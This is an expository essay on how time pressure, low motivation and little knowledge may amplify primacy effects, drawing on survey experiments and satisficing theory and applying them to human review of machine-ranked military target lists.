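# Satisficing, time pressure and low information as amplifiers of primacy effects

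## What order effects and satisficing are, and why they matter for target review

During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American military staff reviewed possible targets that software had helped to find and to put in order of priority. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes that software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026): it drew together intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritize targets. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". A reviewer in that position has a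 list that a machine has ordered and little time for each entry. (The ranking and the haste are reported. That reviewers read down a ranked screen from the top is an inference.)

People who choose from a written list often favour items near the top. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this tendency for decades. One explanation, satisficing theory, predicts that it grows when the task is hard, the person knows or cares little about it, and effort is hard to spare. The question is whether these conditions do strengthen the tendency, and whether a hurried targeting staff works under them, as it appears to. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of list-position effects in a targeting staff, so any answer must be inferred from studies of survey respondents, voters and laboratory volunteers, where the evidence is mixed in places.

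### Target nominations and targeting cells

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that commanders consider for possible action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* uses a broader definition, under which a target can be any area, structure, object, person or group of people. The United States entered a formal reservation on this point. A target nomination is a proposal, still subject to review, that a commander consider a target for attack.

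Under American doctrine, analysts open a folder on a newly proposed entity, fill it in to a set standard and move the entity to a list of candidates. A validation board checks each candidate against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Subordinate commands and other bodies then put forward validated targets for a given period, staff merge these into one prioritized list, and the joint force commander approves it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "nomination" for both the raw proposal and the validated target that a command wants struck next. The term covers both here because someone has to review each.

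A targeting cell is the staff group that develops, reviews and prioritizes nominations. In *Modernizing Army Target Development*, Cody Sorrell, a warrant officer at the US Army's targeting centre, outlines one for a senior army headquarters. It has three targeting officers at its core, the most senior of whom recommends targets for the joint prioritized list. A section of intelligence analysts and a section of imagery and weapons specialists work with them.

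### Primacy and how to measure it

An order effect is a change in what people choose or judge that comes only from the order of presentation. A primacy effect means that people choose an option more often when it appears early in the list than when it appears late, and a recency effect is the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues (2007) use the terms in the same way for questions with two answers, and note that past studies found primacy in some cases, recency in others, and sometimes no order effect.

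In a 1984 survey experiment, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents saw a card with "has good manners" at the top and "is a good student" at the bottom. The rest saw the list in reverse order. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) compared the two groups in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*. They found that 26.4% of respondents chose good manners when it was listed first, compared with 10.1% when it was listed last.

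The measure of primacy is the difference between those two shares:

primacy = share choosing an option when it is first − share choosing it when it is last

This gives a gap of 16.3 percentage points for good manners and 9.9 points (16.4% against 6.5%) for being a good student, so the gap can differ between items on the same list. A negative gap would mean recency.

The gap is the share of people who would choose the option only if it were first, minus the share who would choose it only if it were last. People who would choose it in both positions or in neither don't affect the gap. A gap of 16 points therefore means that position determined whether at least 16 people in 100 chose the option. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because order may have affected nobody or may have moved equal numbers in each direction.

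All this assumes that the two groups differ only in the order they saw. In the 1984 survey, assignment was not purely random, and the people who saw the standard order were somewhat better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. In target review, counting how often a cell's reviewers approved the nominations at the top of the list would not isolate primacy, because those nominations may simply be better. Measuring primacy requires putting the same nomination at the top for some reviewers and at the bottom for others.

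### Satisficing

Satisficing means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and Jon Krosnick brought it into survey methodology. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) contrasts it with optimizing, in which a person interprets the question carefully, searches memory for relevant information, weighs the results and then picks an answer. A weak satisficer goes through all of these steps carelessly, for instance by stopping at the first option that seems reasonable. A strong satisficer skips the search and the weighing, and may agree with whatever the question asserts or pick at random.

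Satisficing can produce primacy because it lets people stop reading early. If most options on a written list are tolerable, a person who reads from the top and stops at the first tolerable one will rarely reach the bottom. But finding one does not prove the other. A satisficer who picks at random shows no primacy, and someone who reads the whole list carefully may still prefer the early items because they set the standard for the later ones.

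### An amplifier is a difference between two gaps

An amplifier is a condition under which the primacy effect is larger than it is without that condition. Time pressure is one candidate. Here are some invented figures for how often reviewers choose a given nomination:

| Invented figures | Chosen when first | Chosen when last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried reviewers | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
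| Hurried reviewers | 32% | 18% | 14 points |

Both groups show primacy. The amplification is the difference between the gaps, 14 − 4 = 10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction between time pressure and order, meaning the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

Showing that pressure amplifies primacy therefore requires comparing the gap with and without pressure. An experimenter who tested only the hurried reviewers would find a gap of 14 points but couldn't tell whether it would have been 4 or 14 without the hurry. Pressure can also change what people choose without amplifying primacy. If the hurried reviewers had chosen the nomination 30% of the time when it was first and 26% when it was last, they would have chosen it more often than the unhurried reviewers in both positions, but the gap would still be 4 points.

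Studies have found amplification in some cases and not in others. Krosnick and Alwin tested whether the order effect in the 1984 survey depended on education. They found statistically significant interactions for obeying parents, being considerate and being a good student, which they interpreted as a stronger order effect among less educated respondents. They found another for good sense and sound judgment but set it aside, because order had made no difference to that item among either the more or the less sophisticated respondents. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* reports no amplification in an experiment with eight questions about satisfaction. The order of the answers consistently changed responses, and the order of the words "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" in the question also changed them for four of the eight questions, but the word order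 did not alter the size of the answer-order effect.

Krosnick's review cites a 1989 study by Mingay and Greenwell that bears on time pressure. They found primacy effects in rating scales that interviewers read aloud, and the effects were stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills. The effects were unrelated to how fast the interviewers read, although a faster pace presumably made the task harder. This is one study of spoken rating scales, which are very different from a ranked list on a screen, so it should not count for much against time pressure as an amplifier. It does show that the amplifiers need separate tests, since evidence for one may not carry over to another.

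Amplification is also hard to detect because it is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes sampling error from all four groups. With 500 people in each cell of the invented table, the estimated amplification of 10 points would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, compared with roughly 2.7 for either gap alone. Estimating an amplification as precisely as a single gap takes about four times as many people in total. So when a small study reports primacy but no significant interaction, the amplifier may be absent, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

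The ranking of two primacy effects can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If an item goes from 3% to 6% when it moves to the top, the gap is 3 points and the share has doubled. If another goes from 30% to 40%, the gap is 10 points, but the share has risen by only a third. Percentage points are the better measure here because they reflect how many people changed their choice, but comparisons between rare and common choices need some care.

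### Picking one, picking several, and judging each in turn

Three tasks look much alike on a screen and give order different ways to matter.

When people pick one option from a list, the options compete, and a person who stops early never considers the rest. If there are only two options and everyone picks one, the first gains as much as the second loses.

People who must pick several items, as in the 1984 survey, have to go past the first acceptable one, but a satisficer can still stop after finding enough. Krosnick and Alwin found the same pattern in both the three qualities people chose and the one they then named as most desirable, but the effects were much stronger for the three. The difference may be partly arithmetic, because three picks from 13 items give each item an average share of 23%, compared with 8% for one pick, and a larger share leaves more room for a gap in percentage points.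 The single pick also came from the three already chosen, so it is not a clean test of picking one item from the full list.

When people judge each item yes or no, the items need not compete. Approving the first doesn't rule out the second or let people stop early. Careless responding instead takes the form of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an assertion whatever its content. Across ten studies that Krosnick summarizes, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Order can still matter in this task, for instance if a reviewer tires and checks later items less closely. But a reviewer who approves every nomination without reading it has a primacy score of zero, so low primacy in a yes-or-no task is not evidence of careful review.

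Target review seems to contain all three tasks. In validation, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, reviewers judge each candidate in turn. Prioritization is closer to picking several, because the draft list may hold more targets than the available forces can engage, and staff draw a "cut line" below those they expect to reach. The line is an estimate, and commanders may engage targets below it or pass over targets above it. A reviewer who decides which nomination to open next would be picking one, but it is conjecture that reviewers work this way. Findings from ballots and questionnaires, where people mostly pick one answer, should apply best to choosing which nominations to look at and which targets go above the line. They are a weaker guide to the yes-or-no judgment about whether a candidate is a lawful target.

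### Effects that resemble primacy

Impression primacy is the tendency for early evidence about a single person or object to outweigh later evidence. Suppose an analyst reads a report that a building stores rockets, then sees images of bakery vans at its door. Giving the report more weight because it came first would be impression primacy, and this could happen with only one nomination on the screen. Krosnick and Alwin drew on studies of impressions, including Solomon Asch's from 1946, when they predicted primacy in written lists, so the two effects may share some psychological causes. But an experiment on the order of evidence about one object does not measure how order affects a choice among many.

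A machine-made ranking can also produce rank deference, which means favouring a highly ranked item because one takes its rank as evidence of merit. This can be sensible if the ranking is good. Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept a machine's output, whether or not it is a list, without the checking that the case calls for. Reviewers ordinarily see the machine's highest-rated item first, so primacy and rank deference both favour that item, and counting choices cannot separate the two effects. An experimenter can separate them by shuffling the list and telling reviewers that the order is random, because any advantage the top item then keeps is not due to deference to its rank.

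## Why satisficing predicts primacy, and what should make it stronger

According to satisficing theory, the top entry has an advantage because people stop looking, or look less hard, before they reach the bottom. This explanation doesn't depend on the machine's judgement. It predicts how large the advantage should be, which conditions should enlarge it and, less obviously, when it should shrink again.

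### From economic man to the survey respondent

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of traditional economics, who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which of his options ranks highest on them. Simon thought that real people and firms fall far short of this. He proposed instead that a person searches until an option meets an aspiration level, which separates good enough from not good enough. This level drops after a run of failures and rises after easy successes.

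Under Simon's rule, the order in which options appear can determine which one is chosen. If two options are both good enough, Simon's searcher takes whichever he meets first, while economic man compares them and takes the better one. Taking the first one can be sensible, because searching for the best option takes time and effort, and sometimes nobody can work out what the best option is.

Survey respondents have more reason than most people to behave like Simon's searcher. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, pointed out that interviewers ask for a lot of mental work and give little in return. Respondents have to count their visits to the doctor over a year, or reduce the ups and downs of their lives to one point on a scale. Some enjoy the challenge or want to help, but many probably satisfy those wishes early in the interview and then grow tired or impatient. In 1991 Krosnick extended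 the idea to other habits survey researchers already knew about, such as endorsing the status quo, giving every item the same rating and saying "don't know".

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) had already divided careful answering into the four steps that Krosnick uses. A respondent asked whether unemployment or inflation is the country's more important problem has to decide what "important" means, recall such things as a neighbour's lost job or the price of food, weigh them, and match the resulting judgement to one of the two answers.

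A weak satisficer hurries through these steps, while a strong one skips the middle two and may look for an easily defended answer in the wording of the question. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, with degrees of weak satisficing in between. These are ways of answering rather than types of person, so the same respondent can move from optimizing towards strong satisficing as a questionnaire goes on.

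### The conditions that should encourage satisficing

Krosnick uses broad definitions of the three conditions that should encourage satisficing: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Difficulty includes obscure wording, information that is hard to recall, a fast-talking interviewer and distractions in the room. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic and having a ready-made opinion on it. Motivation depends on whether the person enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and believes the answers will have useful consequences, and it falls with fatigue.

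An early test of these conditions examined ratings rather than order effects. About a third of the 1,468 adults in the 1980 General Social Survey rated 13 qualities of a child one at a time, on a scale from "not important at all" to "extremely important". Krosnick and Alwin reasoned that a satisficer would pick one point on the scale and use it for every quality. Almost 10% of the respondents gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (education correlated at 0.25 with the variance of a person's ratings), as the theory predicts for ability. Parents, however, varied their ratings no more than people without children, although the topic presumably mattered more to them.

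This is decent evidence for ability and none for motivation, though neither result is decisive. Giving honesty, good manners and good sense the same high rating does not prove carelessness, because someone may believe all three are extremely important. Parenthood is also an indirect measure of motivation, since a parent who cares a great deal about children may still have little interest in a questionnaire.

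### Three routes from satisficing to primacy

Early stopping is the simplest route, and questionnaires invite it, because the people who write them usually offer only reasonable answers.

The second route to primacy affects even people who read further. When people consider whether an answer is right, they tend to look for reasons in its favour and neglect reasons against it, which is called confirmatory bias. They will then find a reason or two for almost any reasonable option. This bias alone would favour every option equally, but it produces primacy because people search for reasons most thoroughly at the top of the list.

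The third route is shallower processing of later options. Krosnick argues that thoughts about the first one or two options clutter the respondent's mind and interfere with thinking about the next ones. A weak satisficer copes by considering the rest only superficially. They read the later options but think of fewer reasons to support them, so they are less likely to choose them.

A record of eye movements or mouse clicks would show whether a person stopped before reaching the bottom of the list. But a person can also look at the later options and give them little thought, so evidence that someone opened every item on a list does not rule out primacy.

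The routes also predict different effects for bad options. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, compare each option to a short persuasive argument. Giving an option more thought produces more agreeing thoughts if it is plausible and more disagreeing thoughts if it is not. An early position therefore helps a plausible option and hurts an implausible one. Early stopping cannot produce this reversal, because people pass over an option they find unacceptable wherever it appears.

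How plausible an option seems depends on the respondent. Putting a liberal policy at the top of a list should raise its support among liberals and lower it among conservatives, and these shifts can cancel out, leaving no visible order effect in the whole sample. Schwarz and Hippler cite evidence for this from a re-analysis of German surveys going back to the early 1960s. They call the evidence preliminary because the surveys used different questions for different ways of presenting the options, and they ask for experiments that hold the questions constant.

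### Why lists read aloud should favour the end

The argument so far assumes that respondents can see the list. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before, and only the last is followed by a pause. The last option therefore gets the most thought and is the easiest to remember, and a respondent with a confirmatory bias will find reasons to choose it. Satisficing should therefore produce recency over the telephone, rather than the primacy it produces with a printed card.

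A few respondents may wait for the end of a spoken list, recall the first option and work forward from there, which would produce a primacy effect. Krosnick expects this to be rare among satisficers because it takes more effort than starting with the option they have just heard.

If recency depends on when people start thinking, a question that prompts them to start early should produce less of it. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) tested this using a large collection of telephone experiments. Some questions sounded complete before the interviewer had read any options ("How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", followed by a choice between trustworthy and dangerous). Others included a phrase such as "which of the following" to signal that people should wait. After controlling for other features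 of the wording, recency was about 1.5 percentage points smaller in the questions that sounded complete, a large difference given that the average recency effect was 2.2 points.

Holbrook and colleagues then timed interviewers' pauses in recordings of 71 interviews. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after an opening sentence that sounded like a complete question, and for 0.32 seconds between the two options of a question phrased as a single sentence. The difference fits the explanation, but it was borderline significant and the recordings covered only one question of each kind, so the pauses are weaker evidence than the wording result.

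Rating scales seem to be an exception. People asked how satisfied they are often have a range of acceptable answers in mind rather than an exact point, and can judge each answer quickly as it comes. If they choose the first answer within that range, they will show a primacy effect whether they read the scale or hear it.

### A model of early stopping

The stopping route is simple enough to put into numbers. Suppose that each option on a list has the same probability *a* of being acceptable to the reader, independently of the others. The reader starts at the top and takes the first acceptable option. To end up with option *k*, the reader must reject the *k* − 1 options above it, each with probability 1 − *a*, and then accept option *k*:

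P(*k*) = *a*(1 − *a*)^(*k* − 1)

With *a* = 0.5, half of these readers take the first option, a quarter take the second, an eighth take the third, and so on. On a list of five, about 3% reach the end without finding anything acceptable. We assume they are then equally likely to choose any of the five.

Optimizers, unlike these satisficers, read every option and choose the best. If the order is random, the best option is equally likely to be in any position, so each position receives 20% of optimizers' choices. The table shows each position's share of all choices when the two groups are mixed.

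| Position | Satisficers only | 20% satisficers, 80% optimizers | 60% satisficers, 40% optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.6% | 26.1% | 38.4% |
| Second | 25.6% | 21.1% | 23.4% |
| Third | 13.1% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| Fourth | 6.9% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Fifth | 3.8% | 16.8% | 10.3% |
| First minus last | 46.9 points | 9.4 points | 28.1 points |

When the proportion of satisficers triples, from 20% to 60%, the gap triples too. In general, with a proportion *s* of satisficers and *n* options:

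gap = *s* × *a* × [1 − (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1)]

Optimizers add equally to the first and last positions, so they affect the formula only through *s*. A condition that turns optimizers into satisficers therefore amplifies the primacy effect.

Conditions can also affect primacy by changing *a*. When people lower their standard of acceptability, more options are acceptable to them, so *a* rises and they stop searching sooner. A satisficer with a high standard, at *a* = 0.2, reads an average of 3.4 options out of five, and the gap among satisficers is 12 points. At *a* = 0.5 the average falls to 1.9 options and the gap is 47 points. At *a* = 0.8 the average is 1.2 options and the gap is 80 points. If every option is acceptable, satisficers always take the first one.

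The two influences multiply. From a baseline of 20% satisficers and *a* = 0.5, raising *s* to 60% adds about 19 points to the gap, and raising *a* to 0.8 adds about 7. Doing both adds 38.5 points, well above the 25 or so from summing the separate effects. If the model is roughly right, summing the effects from experiments that vary one condition at a time will underestimate the effect of several conditions together.

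The model leaves out a lot, including differences in how acceptable the options are and the fact that some people don't start at the top. Letting the aspiration level move, as Simon proposed, matters little here. If the reader's standard drops further down the list, so that *a* rises in equal steps from 0.5 for the first option to 0.9 for the fifth, the gap among satisficers rises only from 47 to 49 points. The exact figures are illustrative. The useful results are the steady decline from one position to the next and the different effects of *s* and *a*.

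### What each amplifier should do

A deadline makes reading each further option harder to justify, so it should both lead more people to satisfice and lower satisficers' standards. It can also produce primacy without any satisficing. For example, a conscientious reader who has time for only three of five options may pick the best of those three. Over many random orders, each of the first three positions gets a third of this reader's choices and the last two get none, a gap of 33 percentage points. This primacy should disappear once people have time to finish the list, but primacy from low standards may persist, because a satisficer with time to spare may still stop early.

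Cognitive load takes up attention and working memory but doesn't reduce the time available, so a reader under load can still reach the last option. Load makes it harder to compare options, because the reader has to hold earlier ones in mind while judging later ones. It should therefore strengthen primacy mainly by making readers process the later options less thoroughly. This prediction is less firm than the one for a deadline, because finding reasons in favour of the early options also takes mental effort, and a load heavy enough to prevent that would remove part of their advantage.

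People with little motivation should choose to stop searching early and leave time unused, while people under a deadline should use all the time they have. Reading times should therefore differ between the two conditions even if the primacy effect is the same size. Raising the stakes, or telling people that they will have to justify their answers, should reduce primacy more when it comes from low motivation than when it comes from lack of time.

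Knowing little about the subject affects both parts of the formula. It makes recall and judgement harder, which makes satisficing more tempting. It also raises *a*, because someone who can't see what is wrong with a poor option will find more options acceptable. Someone who already has an opinion can instead scan the list for the answer that matches it, so the position of that answer should hardly matter. A little knowledge can also remove primacy for reasons unrelated to careful thought, since a person who recognizes only one item on a list may choose it wherever it appears.

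With *a* = 0.5, the model predicts a gap among satisficers of 25 points for two options, 37.5 for three, 47 for five and 50 for thirteen. The gap grows little after five options because few satisficers with that standard get past the fifth. If primacy is much stronger on a list of thirteen than on a list of five, the longer list probably discourages more people from optimizing or takes more time than they have. When standards are higher, the gap keeps growing on longer lists, and with *a* = 0.2 it goes from 12 points for five options to 19 for thirteen.

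The effects of difficulty, ability and motivation should also depend on one another. An easy question gives skilled and unskilled people equally little reason to satisfice, so they should differ mainly on hard questions.

### Where primacy should stop growing

More satisficing does not always mean more primacy. Weak satisficing produces primacy because the person still reads from the top and applies some standard, however low. Under heavier pressure, a person may do neither and choose at random, which makes every position equally likely to be chosen. A strong satisficer who always picks the safest-looking answer, such as the status quo, will pick it wherever it appears in the list. Someone who agrees with everything in a yes-or-no task also shows no primacy.

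The group in the table with 60% satisficers has a gap of 28 points. If the pressure increases until only 20% of the group optimize, 20% stop at the first acceptable option and 60% choose at random, the gap falls to 9.4 points, the same as in the relaxed group where 80% optimize. Someone looking only at the gap would think the two groups were equally careful, even though four times as many people in the relaxed group are looking for the best option.

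The theory therefore predicts that primacy will first rise with pressure and then fall. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds that a deadline didn't increase primacy can reply that it pushed people into strong satisficing. That reply is fair only if there is separate evidence of strong satisficing, such as accuracy falling to the level of guessing or people agreeing with two contradictory statements. Without such evidence, the lack of an increase in primacy should count against the theory.

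### Rival explanations

Economists who study rational inattention start from a different picture of the person choosing. Attention has a cost, and people buy as much of it as the decision is worth. In the standard mathematical version, where the cost is proportional to the amount of uncertainty a person removes, the chance of choosing the option in place *i* is proportional to:

*w*ᵢ × e^(*v*ᵢ / *c*)

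Here *v*ᵢ is the value of the option in place *i*, *c* is the cost of information, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that reflects what the person expects of that place before looking. If the person expects the same of every place, the weights are equal and there is no primacy, however high the cost. If the person expects better options near the top, a higher cost makes the choice depend more on that expectation and less on the options themselves.

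The two theories therefore make different predictions about lists that people know are in random order. Satisficing theory still predicts primacy, and more of it under a deadline, while rational inattention predicts neither unless the lower options take more effort to reach, as they do when the reader has to scroll. People who learn that the best options are at the bottom should start there if they are rationally inattentive, but may keep starting at the top if stopping early is a reading habit. Both theories predict an advantage for the top of a list that a machine has ranked by merit, so such a list does little to distinguish them.

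Memory is an older explanation. People who learn a list of words remember the first and last words best, especially the last if they must recall the list at once. Schwarz and Hippler argue that this explanation fits the survey evidence badly. Respondents answer immediately, so memory should favour the end of the list, yet long lists have typically shown primacy. Those lists are usually on cards that stay in view, so respondents have little to remember. Order effects also appear in questions with only two or three options, which hardly strain memory. The argument seems sound for lists that people can see. When lists are read aloud, memory and the timing of thought should both produce recency, and Krosnick allows for both explanations. Memory would produce primacy if people read a list, lost sight of it and chose after a delay.

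Contrast between neighbouring options can look like an order effect. Schwarz and Hippler describe a German survey in which people picked typically German foods from a list. They were more likely to pick potatoes and noodles when rice came before them, because those foods seemed more German by comparison. A moderate option can look worse after an outstanding one and better after a terrible one, so contrast should average out over many random orders if outstanding and terrible options are equally common and have equally strong effects. Contrast occurs even when people answer carefully and rate every item separately.

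The last rival explanation is that people automatically prefer whatever comes first. They like it immediately, before any deliberation, though careful thought can later override the feeling. This preference should appear even with only two options, and it should favour the first option even when someone reads the list aloud, where satisficing theory predicts recency. It gives the first option an advantage but no obvious reason for the second to beat the fifth, whereas early stopping predicts a decline all the way down the list. Both accounts predict stronger primacy under a deadline, because haste leaves people less time to read and less time to override a first feeling, so an experimenter who wants to choose between them has to compare the positions below the first.

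## Survey experiments that reverse the order of answers

Survey researchers test for order effects by writing two versions of a question that differ only in the order of the answers. They give each version to a random part of the sample and compare the results, a design known as a split ballot. This gives good evidence that order affects which answers people choose. The evidence about what amplifies this effect is weaker, because researchers have mostly studied people who were already careless or poorly informed, rather than assigning people to those conditions at random.

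### Thirteen qualities on a card

In the 1984 General Social Survey experiment, reversing the order of the 13 qualities on the card moved the first to the bottom and left the seventh where it was. Krosnick and Alwin had complete answers from 905 people with the standard card and 446 with the reversed one. The table shows how many people named each quality among their three most desirable.

| Quality | Its two places on the card | Chosen from the higher place | Chosen from the lower place | Gap in points |
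|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 and 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% | 16.3 |
| Good student | 1 and 13 | 16.4% | 6.5% | 9.9 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 and 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 2 and 12 | 24.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 |
| Honest | 3 and 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| Considerate | 3 and 11 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 14.6 |
| Neat and clean | 4 and 10 | 6.6% | 7.4% | −0.8 |
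| Responsible | 4 and 10 | 33.4% | 34.1% | −0.7 |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 5 and 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% | −2.2 |
| Obeys parents | 5 and 9 | 36.8% | 30.7% | 6.1 |
| Self-control | 6 and 8 | 11.5% | 13.7% | −2.2 |
| Gets along with other children | 6 and 8 | 10.8% | 14.4% | −3.6 |

All six qualities that moved between the top three places and the bottom three were chosen significantly more often when they were at the top. Of the other qualities, only obeying parents was chosen significantly more often when it was nearer the top.

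The advantage mostly stops after the third place, plausibly because people had to name three qualities. They were also told in the question that everything on the card might be important, so a satisficer could take the first three and stop. If some respondents did exactly that and everyone else ignored the order, each of the first six gaps would equal the proportion of people who did it. The six gaps average 11.6 points, which would mean about 12 people in 100. This is only a rough estimate, because the gaps range from 4.5 to 17.3 points, which is more variation than sampling error can explain, so the qualities themselves must matter too. A stricter standard among satisficers would fit the abrupt stop less well. If they had found only four qualities in five acceptable, some of them would have had to read past the third, and the fourth place would have kept about half of the first place's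 advantage.

Honesty came first and good judgment second whichever card people saw, although honesty lost 17 points when it appeared lower on the card. The order did change the ranking of the qualities behind them. When the card was reversed, good manners fell from fifth to eleventh and being a good student rose from twelfth to seventh.

The extra choices also seem to have had little to do with what people valued. Krosnick and Alwin used a statistical model in which one underlying preference, for self-direction or for conformity, explains part of each person's answers. The preference was related to the thirteen qualities in the same way under both orders, but good manners, consideration and being a good student each had more unexplained variation when they were near the top of the list. Krosnick and Alwin interpret this as less skilled respondents ranking the early items higher because they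 came early, though random error would look the same in this model.

Interviewers next asked for the three least important qualities, and order made almost no difference. Only the result for good manners changed significantly, with 20.7% of people picking it as one of the least important when it was at the top of the card and 25.8% when it was at the bottom. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people knew the card by then and had three fewer qualities to consider. Order may also affect what people choose more than what they reject. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because everyone picked the most important qualities before the least important.

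Reversing a list is also a cruder test than shuffling it. Readers see honesty right after "tries hard to succeed" on the standard card and right after "neat and clean" on the reversed one. If honesty looks better after one of these than after the other, contrast will account for part of its 17-point gap. Full shuffling would average out this effect and show how the advantage changes from one position to the next.

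### Schooling and vocabulary

To test the prediction about ability, Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had no education beyond high school and knew at most six of the ten words in a vocabulary test with people who had some college education and knew at least seven. All six of the qualities at the ends of the card showed significant primacy in the less skilled group, but only one did in the more skilled group.

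Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that that contrast is partly due to the sizes of the two groups. When they compared the gaps themselves, they found substantially larger gaps among the less skilled respondents for four of the six qualities and somewhat smaller gaps for the other two.

The formal tests of amplification are weaker still. Krosnick and Alwin interpreted three significant interactions as support, with test statistics between 3.86 and 4.36, where the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. A fourth interaction, for trying hard to succeed, was not significant at 3.19. If they tested all thirteen qualities, as their account suggests, a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the threshold to about 8.4, and none of the interactions would be significant. They say that a stricter standard would not change their conclusions. This is right for primacy itself, since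 five of the seven significant gaps would remain significant after the correction, but doubtful for amplification. All four interactions do point the same way, which counts in favour of amplification.

Krosnick and Alwin may have underestimated how much primacy effects grow as cognitive skill falls, because they left out the 8.3% of respondents who gave incomplete answers, and these people had less education and smaller vocabularies than the rest. The imperfect random assignment probably also worked against finding an effect. However, schooling was not randomly assigned, and it is related to income, occupation and familiarity with tests as well as cognitive skill. A stronger effect among the less educated therefore fits satisficing theory but doesn't show that skill is the cause.

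Schuman and Presser reported many split-ballot experiments in their 1981 book. According to Krosnick's *The Impact of Cognitive Sophistication and Attitude Importance* (1992), they saw a tendency towards larger order effects among less educated people, but no interaction approached significance. Krosnick was reluctant to conclude that education and order effects were unrelated, because Schuman and Presser had published no figures and a pooled analysis might have found an association. Narayan and Krosnick returned to those experiments in 1996. According to Holbrook and colleagues, they found stronger order effects among people with the least education than among the middle and top groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

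### Hard questions over the telephone

Holbrook and colleagues analysed the largest set of experiments, 548 from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each experiment offered two answers, and the average number of respondents was 853. Interviewers read the answers aloud, so satisficing theory predicts an advantage for the last one. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last. Recency was significant in 19.2% of the experiments. Primacy was significant in 1.8%, no more than would be expected by chance.

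An average of two points is small compared with the gaps on the 1984 card, but it combines questions that varied widely in difficulty. Holbrook and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of sentences in a question, words per sentence and letters per word, and combined these into an index from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 on this index was associated with an increase of about 1.8 points in recency, which is nearly as large as the average effect. Recency was also 1.9 points larger when the answers were complete sentences than when they were single words.

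Recency also varied with education. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.57 among those with at least some college. Both these Gallup data and the 1996 results suggest that less schooling goes with larger order effects, but they differ on how much schooling it takes to reduce them. In the 1996 results the least educated group differed from all the others, while in the Gallup data the group with at least some college did.

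More importantly, difficulty increased recency most among the least educated respondents. Moving from the bottom of the difficulty index to the top would add an estimated 28 points of recency in the least educated group, 21 in the middle group and only 1 in the most educated, where the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Satisficing theory predicts this pattern, and Holbrook and colleagues describe their result as the first support for the prediction in research on order effects.

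Fatigue seems to matter only in long interviews. Each earlier question added about 0.03 points of recency, so 50 earlier questions would add 1.5. But among the 285 experiments that came after 20 questions or fewer, there was no significant relation. Something other than fatigue could also explain the result, since the analysis compared different questions from different surveys, and late questions may differ from early ones in ways it didn't capture. The same caution applies to difficulty, because the experiments randomized the order of the answers but not which questions had long sentences.

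The order effect grew when the task was hard and when people had less skill, as satisficing theory predicts, but people favoured answers at the end of the list. The results therefore support difficulty and low skill as amplifiers of order effects, but not of primacy in particular. Applying them to a visible list requires assuming that people under strain give some options too little thought whether they hear the list or read it, and that only the neglected options differ. Satisficing theory makes this assumption, but it cannot be tested with the telephone data.

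Memory remains a rival explanation, since it would also account for the larger effect for answers in complete sentences, which are harder to remember. If memory drives the Gallup results, they are weak evidence about order effects in a list that stays on a screen.

### Choosing between two answers on a screen

Primacy effects can be large even when a question has only two answers and people can see both. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (2023), Kraemer, Silber and colleagues asked members of a German online panel whether the state or the individual should be responsible for providing adequate housing. When the state was listed first, 78% chose it, compared with 50% when it was listed last, a gap of 28 points. For the same question, the gap was 15.9 points in the GESIS Panel, a survey of about 4,300 people originally drawn at random from German population registers.

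The gap was much smaller for a question on whether most people can be trusted. It was 7.7 points in the online panel, which was not significant in a sample of about 270, and 6.5 points in the GESIS Panel, which was significant. A plausible explanation is that people already have an opinion about trusting others but have to form one about housing policy, though Kraemer and colleagues did not test this.

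In a test of whether practice changes the effect, the same 271 people answered the housing question in six successive surveys, about a month apart. The gap was 28.0 points in the first survey and remained between 14.1 and 21.4 points in the later ones, but only one of the later gaps was significantly smaller than the first. The order effect on the trust question showed no trend either.

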